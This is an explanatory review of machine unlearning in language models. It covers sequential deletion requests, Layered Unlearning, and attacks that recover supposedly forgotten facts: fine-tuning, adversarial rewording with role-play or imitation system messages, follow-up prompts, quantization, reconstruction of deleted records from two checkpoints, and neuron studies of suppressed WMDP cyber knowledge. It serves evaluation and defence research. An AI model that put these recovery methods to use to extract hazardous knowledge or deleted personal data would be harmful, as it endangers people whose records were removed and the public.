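$$\text{F.D.}=\max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}}-1\right|\right)$$

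$F$ combines the model's probability, ROUGE and token accuracy on the forget set, and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference. A forget degree (F.D.) of 1 means that $F$ matches $F_{\text{ref}}$ exactly. Retain utility is calculated with the same formula on the retain set.

On Llama-3-8B, FIT's forget degree fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300, and its retain utility fell from 0.88 to 0.71. The final model scored 65.6% on MMLU, compared with 66.0% for the reference. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scored zero on both measures after 60 requests and could not solve any school mathematics problems after 300. On the larger Qwen3-14B, FIT ended with a forget degree of 0.89 and a retain utility of 0.78. The MMLU score again fell by less than a point, but accuracy on the mathematics problems was 74.3%, compared with 84.8% for the reference, so testing with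 a broad exam alone can miss a considerable loss of ability.

A model with a forget degree of 0.73 is 27% away from the reference, but it could have either remembered too much or forgotten too much. The rankings are also unstable. ALKN collapsed within a few requests in Belieni and colleagues' experiments, but had a forget degree of 0.60 and an MMLU score of 62.2% after 300 requests in Xu and colleagues'. The two teams used different models, data and tuning, and each was testing a competitor's method.

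*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) scores each unlearned topic separately, because a pooled score can hide the return of one early topic. With the paper's method, JensUn++, a model unlearned four topics in this order: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. After the fourth round, the model's measured knowledge was still 0% for each of the first three topics and was 12% for the last. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) also reports that earlier forgetting held over three rounds, which included sentences about different Harry Potter characters. Later rounds did not undo earlier ones in these tests, but the sequences were short and the tests measured only the models' outputs.

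### Layered Unlearning

Qian and colleagues unlearn in repeated rounds to make a deletion harder to reverse. They hypothesize that unlearning all the facts at once creates a single *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses all of them. Training on any of the facts would then disable the inhibitor for the rest, which would explain the recoveries in the held-out facts test.

Layered Unlearning splits the forget set into $k$ folds, $F_1$ to $F_k$, and works in $k$ stages. If $R$ is the ordinary retain set and $U$ is any unlearning method that takes a model, a forget set and a retain set, stage $i$ computes

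$$\theta_i=U\big(\theta_{i-1},\;F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i,\;R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\big)$$

The model unlearns all folds up to the current one while training to keep those still to come. With three folds, A, B and C, the stages are:

| Stage | Forgets | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and the retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | The retain set |

At stage 1, the model can't suppress all three folds at once, because it must still answer questions about B and C. It has to develop an inhibitor for A alone, $I_A$. Stage 2 adds one that covers A and B, $I_{AB}$, and stage 3 adds one that covers everything, $I_{ABC}$. In the terms of the gate model, fold A now sits behind three gates, B behind two and C behind one:

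$$b_A=k_A\,g_A\,g_{AB}\,g_{ABC},\qquad b_B=k_B\,g_{AB}\,g_{ABC},\qquad b_C=k_C\,g_{ABC}$$

Here $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_C$ are the strengths of the underlying knowledge, and shutting any one of a fold's gates hides that fold's knowledge. An attacker who retrains the model on one fold has to open all of that fold's gates, and this determines what other knowledge the attacker recovers.

| Attacker holds | Inhibitors disabled | Inhibitors left | Other folds recovered |
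|---|---|---|---|
| A | $I_A$, $I_{AB}$, $I_{ABC}$ | None | B and C |
| B | $I_{AB}$, $I_{ABC}$ | $I_A$ | C |
| C | $I_{ABC}$ | $I_A$, $I_{AB}$ | None |

The barrier should therefore work in one direction, protecting early folds from an attacker who has the later ones. This happened in a simple classifier with two folds. Standard unlearning reduced accuracy on A to 2%, and retraining on B raised it back to 93%. After layered unlearning, retraining on B raised accuracy on A to only 30%, while retraining on A still restored accuracy on B almost completely.

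Layered Unlearning doesn't handle deletion requests that arrive over time. The developer needs every fold (a subset of the data to be unlearned) at the start, because the early stages train the model to keep the later folds. Every stage also reuses the earlier folds, so a company would have to keep a person's records to continue removing them from the model.

### Multiple-choice questions and raw text

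Qian and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, MMLU and the Years data set of dated events. They assigned questions to folds at random and used RMU for unlearning. The attacker needs access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, one fold of the forgotten material, and enough compute for a few passes over it. He trains the model on either multiple-choice questions or raw text covering the same material. The evaluator then tests the model on a fold the attacker doesn't have, where random guessing would score 25%.

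| Data | Attacker holds | Tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, questions | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | B | A | 41% | 48% | 31% | 44% |
| WMDP | C | A | 43% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
| WMDP | A | C | 45% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| MMLU | B | A | 52% | 65% | 30% | 54% |
| MMLU | C | A | 53% | 64% | 33% | 39% |
| MMLU | A | C | 51% | 64% | 56% | 64% |
| Years | B | A | 56% | 59% | 40% | 33% |
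| Years | C | A | 54% | 58% | 29% | 32% |
| Years | A | C | 55% | 58% | 50% | 53% |

When the attack used multiple-choice questions, the layers protected fold A on all three data sets. An attacker with fold C raised the score on A to only 26% on WMDP and 29% on Years, barely above guessing. This protection left the last fold, C, more exposed on WMDP and MMLU, where an attacker with fold A recovered more of it than after plain RMU.

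Training on raw text instead of questions removed much of the protection. On MMLU, an attacker with fold B scored 30% on fold A after training on questions and 54% after training on text. In the WMDP tests where the attacker had later folds and tried to recover earlier ones, switching to text raised the score by an average of 10 points after layered RMU and 5 points after plain RMU. Qian and colleagues suggest that text realigns the model's internal representations more directly, which would matter most for a method such as RMU that works by scrambling them. This makes the method less secure in practice, since a real attacker is more likely to have papers on a subject than a set of exam questions. On Years, however, text worked no better than questions overall and sometimes worse.

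With SimNPO instead of RMU, the barrier was weaker but worked in both directions. Training on WMDP questions from B restored A to 42% rather than 54%, and training on A restored C to 41% rather than 50%. Training on raw text made less difference with SimNPO.

RMU pushes all forget-set text toward the same random direction. Qian and colleagues tested whether using a different direction for each fold could replace the layered stages. An attacker who trained on WMDP questions from B still reached 42% on A, about the same as after ordinary RMU, so the benefit comes from forgetting some folds while keeping others.

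The method did little harm to general ability. With layered RMU, accuracy on retained MMLU questions fell by at most one percentage point after unlearning WMDP or Years, and from 59% to 54% after unlearning parts of MMLU. But each stage needs careful tuning, and the model has to distinguish every pair of folds, which makes large numbers of folds impractical. The attacks all used one fixed training configuration, so a more persistent attacker might recover more of the unlearned knowledge. Qian and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning on harmless text.

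### Whether more rounds remove more

If each round of unlearning removed some knowledge, fold A should become harder to recover the more times the model unlearns it. Qian and colleagues' runs with two, three and four folds allow a rough check, because the model unlearns A two, three and four times respectively. In this check, the attacker has raw text for every fold except A.

| WMDP folds | Times A was unlearned | Score on A, layered RMU | Score on A, plain RMU |
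|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 41% | 51% |
| 3 | 3 | 47% | 54% |
| 4 | 4 | 51% | 55% |

Recovery got easier as the number of rounds increased. Some of the rise is explained by the attacker holding a larger share of the data in the later rows, and differences of a few points could be chance with folds this small. But there is no sign that the extra rounds made the knowledge harder to recover. An attacker holding A could also recover C on all three data sets, although the model had just unlearned C and the attacker's training data did not contain it.

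The scores before any attack support the same conclusion. After three-fold layered RMU, the model answered 15% of the WMDP questions in fold A correctly. A model guessing at random on about 245 questions would very rarely score so low. Scoring reliably below chance usually requires some information about which answers are correct, although a strong preference for letters that happen to be wrong could have the same effect.

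Layered Unlearning is therefore best understood as several layers of suppression over knowledge that is still in the model. The layers are useful because an attacker who has the wrong fold or only exam questions recovers much less. They also work better than repeated refusal training would if each session only reinforced the same suppression.

The evidence on ordinary sequences of requests is thinner. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) states that unlearning remains fragile over repeated rounds, as it is after a single round. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on retained text, unrelated text and a mixture of the two. FIT had the highest forget degree after fine-tuning on the mixture and was competitive after the other two. However, Xu and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker no forgotten facts, so a stronger attack might recover more. Belieni and colleagues ran no relearning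 attacks. Each round also gives an attacker another pair of models to compare, one from before a deletion and one from after.

Some methods for repeated requests don't try to remove knowledge from the model. *CURaTE* (2026) handles new requests in real time by leaving the weights unchanged and refusing questions that resemble a stored request. O³ also leaves the original weights unchanged and relies on an add-on. Anyone with a copy of either model can run it without the filter or add-on. COP does change the weights, but it prevents later rounds from altering earlier deletions. If the first round only suppressed Alice's data, COP will tend to keep it suppressed rather than removed while the model unlearns Bob's.

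## Recovery without further training

An attacker can recover unlearned content without further training by rewording the question, storing the weights at lower precision, or comparing the model with an older version.

### Rewording the question

Gupta and colleagues ran the main test of rewording. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these, SPUL and ICUL, add material before each question to steer the model away from the answer, without changing the weights. These two methods had a forget quality of 0.006 or lower with the largest forget set, so Gupta and colleagues didn't attack them. They attacked the other four after unlearning two authors, or 40 questions.

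A second language model wrote the attacks in eight styles. Some gave the unlearned model a role to play or claimed special authority, while others posed the question as a hypothetical or as a passage to complete. If an attack failed, the second model revised it and tried again. A third model compared each reply with the true answer and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. An attacker needs only the ability to question the unlearned model and enough compute to run a second small model.

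| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Leaks, imitation system messages | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Leaks, passage to complete | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Leaks, multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Leaks, average of all eight styles | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

AltPO penalises the true answer and rewards a plausible alternative. RMU leaked the most, but its forget quality was well below that of the others. The other three methods leaked at most 75.3%, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), an account of the study by its authors, describes a gap between a model appearing to forget information and that information being resistant to recovery.

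The size of that gap depends on the judge, which made serious mistakes. One of the three disagreements in the manual check of ten replies concerned a fictional author whose father is a florist and whose mother is a game developer. The SimNPO model's reply gave their jobs as architect and journalist, yet the judge scored it 0.739. Three replies that contained the true answer word for word scored lower, between 0.412 and 0.646. Raising the threshold would therefore discard some real leaks before this false one.

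The false reply has eleven of the true answer's fourteen words in the same order, which may be why it scored so high. Gupta and colleagues support the judge by citing its correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L across 1,280 replies, but ROUGE-L also gives credit for a wrong answer in the right sentence form. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that a smaller Llama model retrained without data on the same two authors still scored 0.414 on questions about them.

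An obvious control is to attack a never-trained reference in the same way. Gupta and colleagues had such a model available, since forget quality is measured against one, but they didn't attack it. Let $L$ be the unlearned model's leak rate, $B$ the rate before unlearning and $F$ the rate for the never-trained reference. The share of real leakage that survives unlearning is then roughly

$$\frac{L-F}{B-F}$$

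For NPO, $L$ is 72.8% and $B$ is 87.5%. About 74% of the real leakage would have survived if $F$ were 30%, but only 16% if $F$ were 70%. Both values of $F$ are hypothetical, and the published results can't show which is closer to the true value. Repeated attempts also raise $F$, because each new reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Even $B$ is uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues attribute the 87.5% to an "unprotected base model" that they don't define. They presumably mean the model that had learned all the authors, but elsewhere they use "base language model" for Llama before it learned them. If they attacked that earlier model, it had a leak rate of 87.5% before it had learned the information it was supposed to leak.

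The models did output some facts that unlearning was meant to remove. One reply correctly named the Prix Goncourt as an award won by a fictional author, and another reproduced a long sentence about how a second author's writing was shaped by his parents' professions. A model could hardly have guessed either. The study's main example is less convincing. A model unlearned with SimNPO answered that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which it could have guessed from the name.

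Evidence of real leaks is weakest for RMU, despite its 84.3% leak rate. Two of its three audited replies wrongly described one of the authors as a writer on computer programming, and the judge counted one of those replies as a leak. The human reader rated the third reply a partial leak, but the question had already given much of the information it revealed.

Ten replies chosen to cover different methods and attacks can't give an error rate, and 40 questions about two authors are a small sample. The study is good evidence that rewording can recover some unlearned facts, but it doesn't establish that most of them remained accessible. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that the metrics in adversarial tests of unlearning often rely on spurious correlations.

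Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without adversarial wording. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) passed a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. ROUGE-L counts shared words, and a correct reply in Japanese shares very few with an English reference answer. Unless the researchers translated the replies and reference answers into the same language before scoring, the measure would miss most leaks in languages distant from English. The threshold is also below the 0.414 that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' retrained model averaged in English, so a rate near zero probably reflects the language of the replies at least as much as what unlearning removed.

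### A stricter judge and a longer search

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) introduced the revise-and-retry attack that Gupta and colleagues adapted. An attacking model writes versions of a question, keeps those that draw the most revealing replies and varies them again, up to a total of 4,220 versions per question. On 400 TOFU questions, the attack recovered between 8.25% and 60% of the answers from a small Llama model, depending on the unlearning method, compared with between 0% and 4.75% for plain questioning.

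Their judge was much stricter than Gupta and colleagues'. In a manual check, it classed replies that scored about 0.8 as not leaked, because they contained traces of the answer but were ambiguous. RMU's leak rate under this judge was 16.5%, the second-lowest of seven methods, whereas in Gupta and colleagues' test it was the highest of four. The models and forget sets differed, but we would expect this reversal if many of RMU's apparent leaks were wrong answers in the right form.

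REBEL gives the attacking model the hidden answer while it writes the questions, so it could put hints in them. A real attacker would have neither the answer nor a way to tell when the search had succeeded. This matters most for WMDP, where Rybak and colleagues attacked models on 100 multiple-choice biology questions. Plain questioning gave the right letter for 21% to 32% of them, and the search raised this to between 31% and 93%. A model that chose a letter at random for every new prompt would hit the right one within ten tries 94% of the time. The tested models varied their answers less than that, since sampling a thousand replies found the right letter for only 24% to 66% of the questions. But an attacking model that is given the right letter can also find prompts that steer a model toward it, whether or not that model has retained the knowledge.

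The results suggest that resistance to questions and resistance to fine-tuning are different properties. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar WMDP scores and relearned at similar speeds, but the search succeeded on 60% of the questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. On TOFU, however, SimNPO leaked more than NPO.

### Asking the model to reconsider

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used ordinary follow-up questions that any user might ask. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. After each answer to a multiple-choice question, they either asked the model to reconsider or, if the answer was wrong, told it so. In a third version, they also barred it from repeating its wrong answer. These are the biology scores for the Llama model:

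| Model | First answer | Asked to reconsider | Told it was wrong | Wrong answer also barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| No unlearning | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 25.7% | 48.0% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| NPO with retain training | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 31.9% | 53.8% |

In the last two columns, random guessing would score 50%, because the model keeps its correct answers and gets a second try at the rest. A guesser who always changes a wrong answer gets 25% right on the first try and a third of the remaining 75% on the second. An attacker who doesn't know the answers couldn't use these two versions, because they couldn't tell the model which answers were wrong.

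The second column is the most informative because a request to reconsider contains no information about the answer, so guessing still gives 25%. With NPO, the score rose from 25.4% to 52.8%, and its margin above chance was then about 69% of the original model's in the same test. The attack requires only one extra message. It was weaker on Zephyr-7B, where the models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO reached 25% to 37%.

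Gradient ascent and NPO had badly damaged these models. The two Llama versions in the table scored 26.8% and 30.0% on MMLU, down from 57.4% before unlearning, so they had almost stopped answering multiple-choice questions of any kind. The follow-up may have restored some of that general ability along with the biology. That still counts as suppression, but a developer would probably not release models this damaged. When Pan and Wang unlearned more aggressively, the follow-ups recovered less, and the models stopped changing their answers when challenged.

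RMU left general ability nearly intact and resisted the follow-ups. Pan and Wang suspect that this resistance reflects rigid behaviour rather than deeper erasure, because the RMU model rarely changed its answer even when told it was wrong. But rigidity can't explain the last column, where the model had to choose a different answer and corrected 36.8% of its mistakes, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing. RMU appears to block this kind of questioning effectively, even though fine-tuning on a handful of harmless examples defeats it.

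Longer conversations before the question had less effect. None of the unlearned models scored above about 35% on the final biology question, whether the earlier turns concerned biology or sociology. But low scores don't show that the knowledge is gone. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that researchers found correct answers still ranked first inside 14 of 23 unlearned models.

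### Storing the weights at lower precision

A model can also recover forgotten knowledge without anyone attacking it. Developers and users often *quantize* a model to save memory, rounding its weights to a small set of values. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that developed NPO) found that this rounding can undo unlearning. The paper tested gradient ascent and NPO on the news articles and Harry Potter books in MUSE. With the versions that also protect the retain set, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. For one version of gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

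The reason lies in the size of the changes. For a block of weights $w$ stored with $N$ bits, the rounding is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between neighbouring values. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.23 to 0.21. All these numbers are invented.

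| Storage | Step $\Delta$ | Original weight | Unlearned weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | None | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 8-bit | 0.00625 | 0.23125 | 0.2125 | 0.01875 |
| 4-bit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Compressing the model to 8 bits preserves most of the change made by unlearning. At 4 bits, the original weight and the unlearned weight both round to 0.2, so the change disappears. If this happens to most of the weights, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original, which still has the knowledge.

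Some small changes survive rounding. At 4 bits, a weight that moves from 0.251 to 0.249 crosses a rounding boundary, so a change of 0.002 becomes a change of 0.1. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of size $\delta$ smaller than the rounding step $\Delta$ crosses a boundary with probability $\delta/\Delta$. For a change of 0.002, that probability is 32% at 8 bits and 2% at 4 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which a change smaller than half a step is likely to leave the weight in the same rounding interval.

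Unlearning is designed to change a model's weights only slightly. Zhang and colleagues point out that MUSE uses a peak learning rate (the size of each training update) about a thirtieth of the one used to train Llama 3 8B. Training on the retain set also keeps the weights close to the original. Both choices protect the model's general ability but make it easier for rounding to erase the changes.

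Recovery after quantization is stronger evidence of suppression than recovery after many relearning attacks, because quantization gives the model no text from which to relearn the answers. The scores still measure overlap in wording, so some of the gain could come from restored phrasing. Quantizing a model that was never trained on the unlearned material, and comparing its scores, would show how much. The attack needs a copy of the weights and very little compute. A company that applies unlearning to a full-precision model and then quantizes it for its customers could restore the knowledge by accident.

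Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this by making larger updates, limited to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. They found the results very sensitive to the training settings. Later methods claim more success:

- *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal representations and reports no consistent recovery after 8-bit or 4-bit quantization on MUSE and WMDP, although 4-bit storage reduced general performance somewhat.
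- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method, MASC, keeps recitation of the forget set low at 4 bits. On the Harry Potter books, knowledge of the forgotten material fell from 30.9 to 25.5. On the news articles it rose from 19.4 to 28.8, which is a considerable recovery even though the paper presents the result as robust.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights at which small rounding errors do little to reverse the forgetting. On the news articles, it improved the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8.0% compared with Zhang and colleagues' remedy, while altering only about 0.1% of the weights.

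These results suggest that developers can avoid the problem, and they can easily check for it by testing the compressed model before releasing it. But a method can survive rounding because its changes are large or because its effect tolerates small errors, even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Questioning or quantizing an unlearned model recovers knowledge that remains in it. Comparing the model with its version from before unlearning can reveal deleted data even when none remains in the unlearned model, because the older version still contains it.

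A model usually gives text it has memorised a higher probability than a model that wasn't trained on that text. For most other text, versions from before and after a deletion give similar probabilities. An attacker with both versions can therefore search for the deleted text by looking for passages with a much higher probability under the old version than under the new one. The more completely the developer removes a record, the more clearly it stands out in this comparison. Exact retraining, the ideal form of unlearning, gives the attacker a clean baseline.

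The model from before unlearning contains the deleted text along with a great deal of other memorised text. Comparing it with the unlearned model shows which part someone wanted removed, which can itself be sensitive. For example, if a hospital deletes one patient's record from a model, the difference between the two versions points to that patient.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearned but not Forgotten*, demonstrated this after exact unlearning. According to *TRACE* (2026), their attack reconstructs the rest of a deleted text from the gap between the two models' probabilities, but the attacker has to know how the text begins. That is difficult for an unknown document but easier for standardised records, which might open with a name and a date of birth.

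*TRACE* removes this requirement, but its attacker needs the full weights of both versions. It also targets approximate unlearning rather than exact retraining. The attack first compares the embedding layers of the two versions, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning on a text changes the lists for the tokens in that text, so the lists that differ between them show which tokens the unlearning data contained. This reduces the search from the whole vocabulary to a much smaller set.

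The attack then builds sentences from these tokens one step at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. It ranks them by *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text, which is low for text the model considers likely. If $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are a candidate's perplexities under the two versions, its score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}-P_{\text{old}}}{P_{\text{old}}^{\,A}}$$

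The exponent $A$ grows with the length of the candidate, so that the search tolerates odd-looking openings but demands more natural text later. An invented example with $A=1$ shows why the formula needs the denominator:

| Candidate text | Old perplexity | New perplexity | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 8 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Deleted record | 3 | 60 | 57 | 19 |
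| Nonsense | 5,000 | 5,400 | 400 | 0.08 |

The difference in perplexity alone would favour the nonsense. Dividing by the old perplexity ranks the deleted record far above the other texts, because it is the only one that was likely under the old version of the model but is unlikely under the new one.

The researchers fine-tuned several open models on text from TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, unlearned some of it with versions of gradient ascent and NPO, and then ran the attack. On Llama-2-7B, the attack recovered every word in order for 90% to 96% of the deleted TOFU samples and 92.5% to 96% of the MUSE samples, depending on the unlearning method. A search that used perplexity without the comparison recovered at most 29% of the TOFU samples and 37.5% of the MUSE samples. The attack was less successful on some smaller models, such as Qwen2.5-3B, where it fully recovered 65% to 71% of the TOFU samples.

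Adding retain-set training to the unlearning hardly affected the comparison on Llama-2-7B. But it lowered the simpler search's success rate on TOFU from 28.75% to 7.5%, probably because training on the retained text changed the lists for many more tokens.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The models had recently memorised the deleted samples through fine-tuning, and text that appeared once in pretraining would probably leave a weaker trace. The researchers also set the breadth of the search from the number of samples unlearned together, which an outsider would have to estimate. The success rates count how many deleted samples appear among the reconstructions but not how many of the other reconstructions were false, and an attacker wouldn't know which were correct.

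The first step also depends on the unlearning method. If the method freezes the embedding layer, as RMU does by training only a few other layers, the lists don't change, so the attacker can't use them to identify any tokens. Retraining from scratch changes all the lists, which doesn't help him either. In both cases, he could still compare the two versions' probabilities, as Wu and colleagues did, but he would need another way to narrow the search.

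A company that keeps its weights private can reduce the risk by restricting access to old checkpoints or deleting them. The drawback is that companies use old checkpoints to audit their systems and undo faulty updates. If a developer publishes an unlearned version of an open-weight model, anyone who kept the original can compare the two.

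## What 23 unlearned models still contain

Comparing a model before and after unlearning can show how the unlearning works. As part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for 23 public checkpoints of models trained to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

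### Ranking the answers instead of the letters

On the usual WMDP test, which goes by the most probable letter, accuracy on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions had dropped toward chance, Infobae reports. Shone and Dunlap also scored the models without letters, by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. For a question $q$ with options $a_1$ to $a_4$, this kind of scoring picks

$$\hat\jmath=\arg\max_j\prod_t P(a_{j,t}\mid q,\,a_{j,<t})$$

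where $a_{j,t}$ is the $t$-th token of option $j$ and $a_{j,<t}$ is everything before it in that option.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 28% and the correct letter, C, only 24%. The usual test marks it wrong. If the same model gives the text of option C a probability of 0.002 and no other option more than 0.0005, ranking by text marks it right. (These numbers are invented.)

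In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right. Computing the score requires access to the model's probabilities, but no training and very little compute. It also requires a list of options that includes the correct answer, so it can't help an attacker who has no idea what the answer is.

Ranking by text doesn't always reveal more knowledge than letters do, and it revealed much less in Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. A low score on just one of these measures is weak evidence that knowledge is gone, though a high score on either can be evidence that it remains.

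### How much guessing could explain

A model with no knowledge of cybersecurity would rank the correct text first about 25% of the time. With independent guesses, it would practically never answer more than half of several hundred questions correctly. But an unlearned model's guesses may not be independent of the original's. The original got some questions right by luck or from cues in the wording, and the unlearned model may still rank the same options first.

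Suppose, for example, that the original model knew the answers to 24% of the questions and guessed the rest with 25% accuracy. It would score 43%, about what Li and colleagues measured for Zephyr-7B on cybersecurity, and lucky guesses would make up 44% of its correct answers. The table shows how often an unlearned version would rank the correct text first on the questions the original got right.

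| What the unlearned version keeps | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|
| No knowledge, new guesses | 25% |
| No knowledge, the original's guesses | 58% |
| All the knowledge, new guesses | 67% |
| All the knowledge and the original's guesses | 100% |

In the second row, the model has lost all its knowledge of the subject and still passes the halfway mark. This is an extreme case, because unlearning would probably change some of the guesses. The problem is also smaller when the original model scores higher. If it had scored 60%, the figure in the second row would fall to 42%.

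A share only slightly above half is therefore weak evidence that a model still has the knowledge. The count of 14 would be more informative alongside each model's exact share and the score of a similar model with little training in cybersecurity. The count also doesn't mean that 61% of unlearning methods fail, since the sample consists of whichever checkpoints were public. The stronger evidence is that the answers return when the models' internal activity is changed.

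### Noise triggered by cybersecurity text

Shone and Dunlap study individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. Each neuron has an activation, which depends on the text, and a fixed output vector. It multiplies the two and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer:

$$h_{\text{after}}=h_{\text{before}}+\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $h$ is the running total, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on text $x$, and $w_i$ is its output vector.

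In the first mechanism Shone and Dunlap describe, unlearning makes certain neurons 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, according to Infobae, but leaves them only weakly active on other text. The extra activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular kind of input switches on, in this case any text about cybersecurity.

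Noise can hide an answer without deleting it. As an invented example, suppose the useful part of the running total has length 10, and the affected neurons add a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The useful part makes up 99.5% of the total's length. If the neurons become 50 times more active, that falls to 20%. Models like these rescale the total before each layer uses it, so the later layers receive a much weaker useful signal, although the weights that produced it haven't changed.

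The methods that did best on the usual test used a trigger. A trigger does well on that test because it lowers scores on the targeted subject and barely changes the rest of the model.

If the noise pushes the total in a consistent direction, an experimenter can take that direction out. With $\hat d$ as the direction, scaled to length one, the standard formula is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

Shone and Dunlap removed one such shift from models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that the correct text ranked first 32% to 47% of the time before the removal and 72% to 84% of the time afterward. These are presumably shares of the questions that the original model got right, since small open models score far below 84% on the whole set.

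On that reading, these models started below the halfway mark, so they would be among the nine that seemed to have lost most of the answers, and not all nine could count as successful removals. Guessing also explains much less here. In the example with a 43% original, old guesses alone reach 58%. Reaching 72% would take at least a third of the original knowledge, and reaching 84% would take at least three fifths.

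The result also weakens an early argument that unlearning does more than mask knowledge. Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers could barely identify the right answers from the activations of models unlearned with CUT. If this is the same CUT, the two results are compatible. The noise may have stopped the model from working out the answer, leaving the classifiers nothing to find, even though the weights could still produce the answer once the noise was gone.

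### Restoring a few dozen neurons

In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a small group of neurons to their state before unlearning. 凤凰网 reports that restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on which neurons they restored and not just on making the model slightly more like the original.

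The random control doesn't rule out that the restored neurons, which came from the original model, carried the deleted facts back with them. Research on how models recall facts makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) counted how many neurons they had to switch off before a model got a fact wrong. The number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of 18 facts, according to 凤凰网. If a single fact is usually spread over that many neurons, a few dozen could hardly hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions.

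Restoring neurons is useful mainly as a diagnostic, because it shows how small a change separates the unlearned model from one that ranks the answers correctly. It is of little use as an attack, since it requires full access to the unlearned weights and a copy of the original neurons, and anyone with the original model can ask it the questions directly.

Infobae notes that the study didn't test whether any of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Li and colleagues describe WMDP as a proxy, and recognising a fact among four options is much easier than using it. The checkpoints were public research models, not Anthropic's commercial systems.

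### Answers suppressed near the output

According to Shone and Dunlap, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (which trains against simulated relearning attacks) work differently. Models trained with these methods appear to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. A group of neurons that was already active on every kind of text becomes 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times more active with TAR.

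These neurons respond to all text, so the damage extends beyond cybersecurity. This fits many earlier tests, in which models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO had poor general performance. Infobae's statement that general performance held up therefore can't apply equally to every checkpoint.

Late suppression follows naturally from how most of these methods train. Gradient ascent and NPO penalise only the probability of the final answer, which a change close to the output can lower. The earlier layers can still compute the right answer without increasing the penalty.

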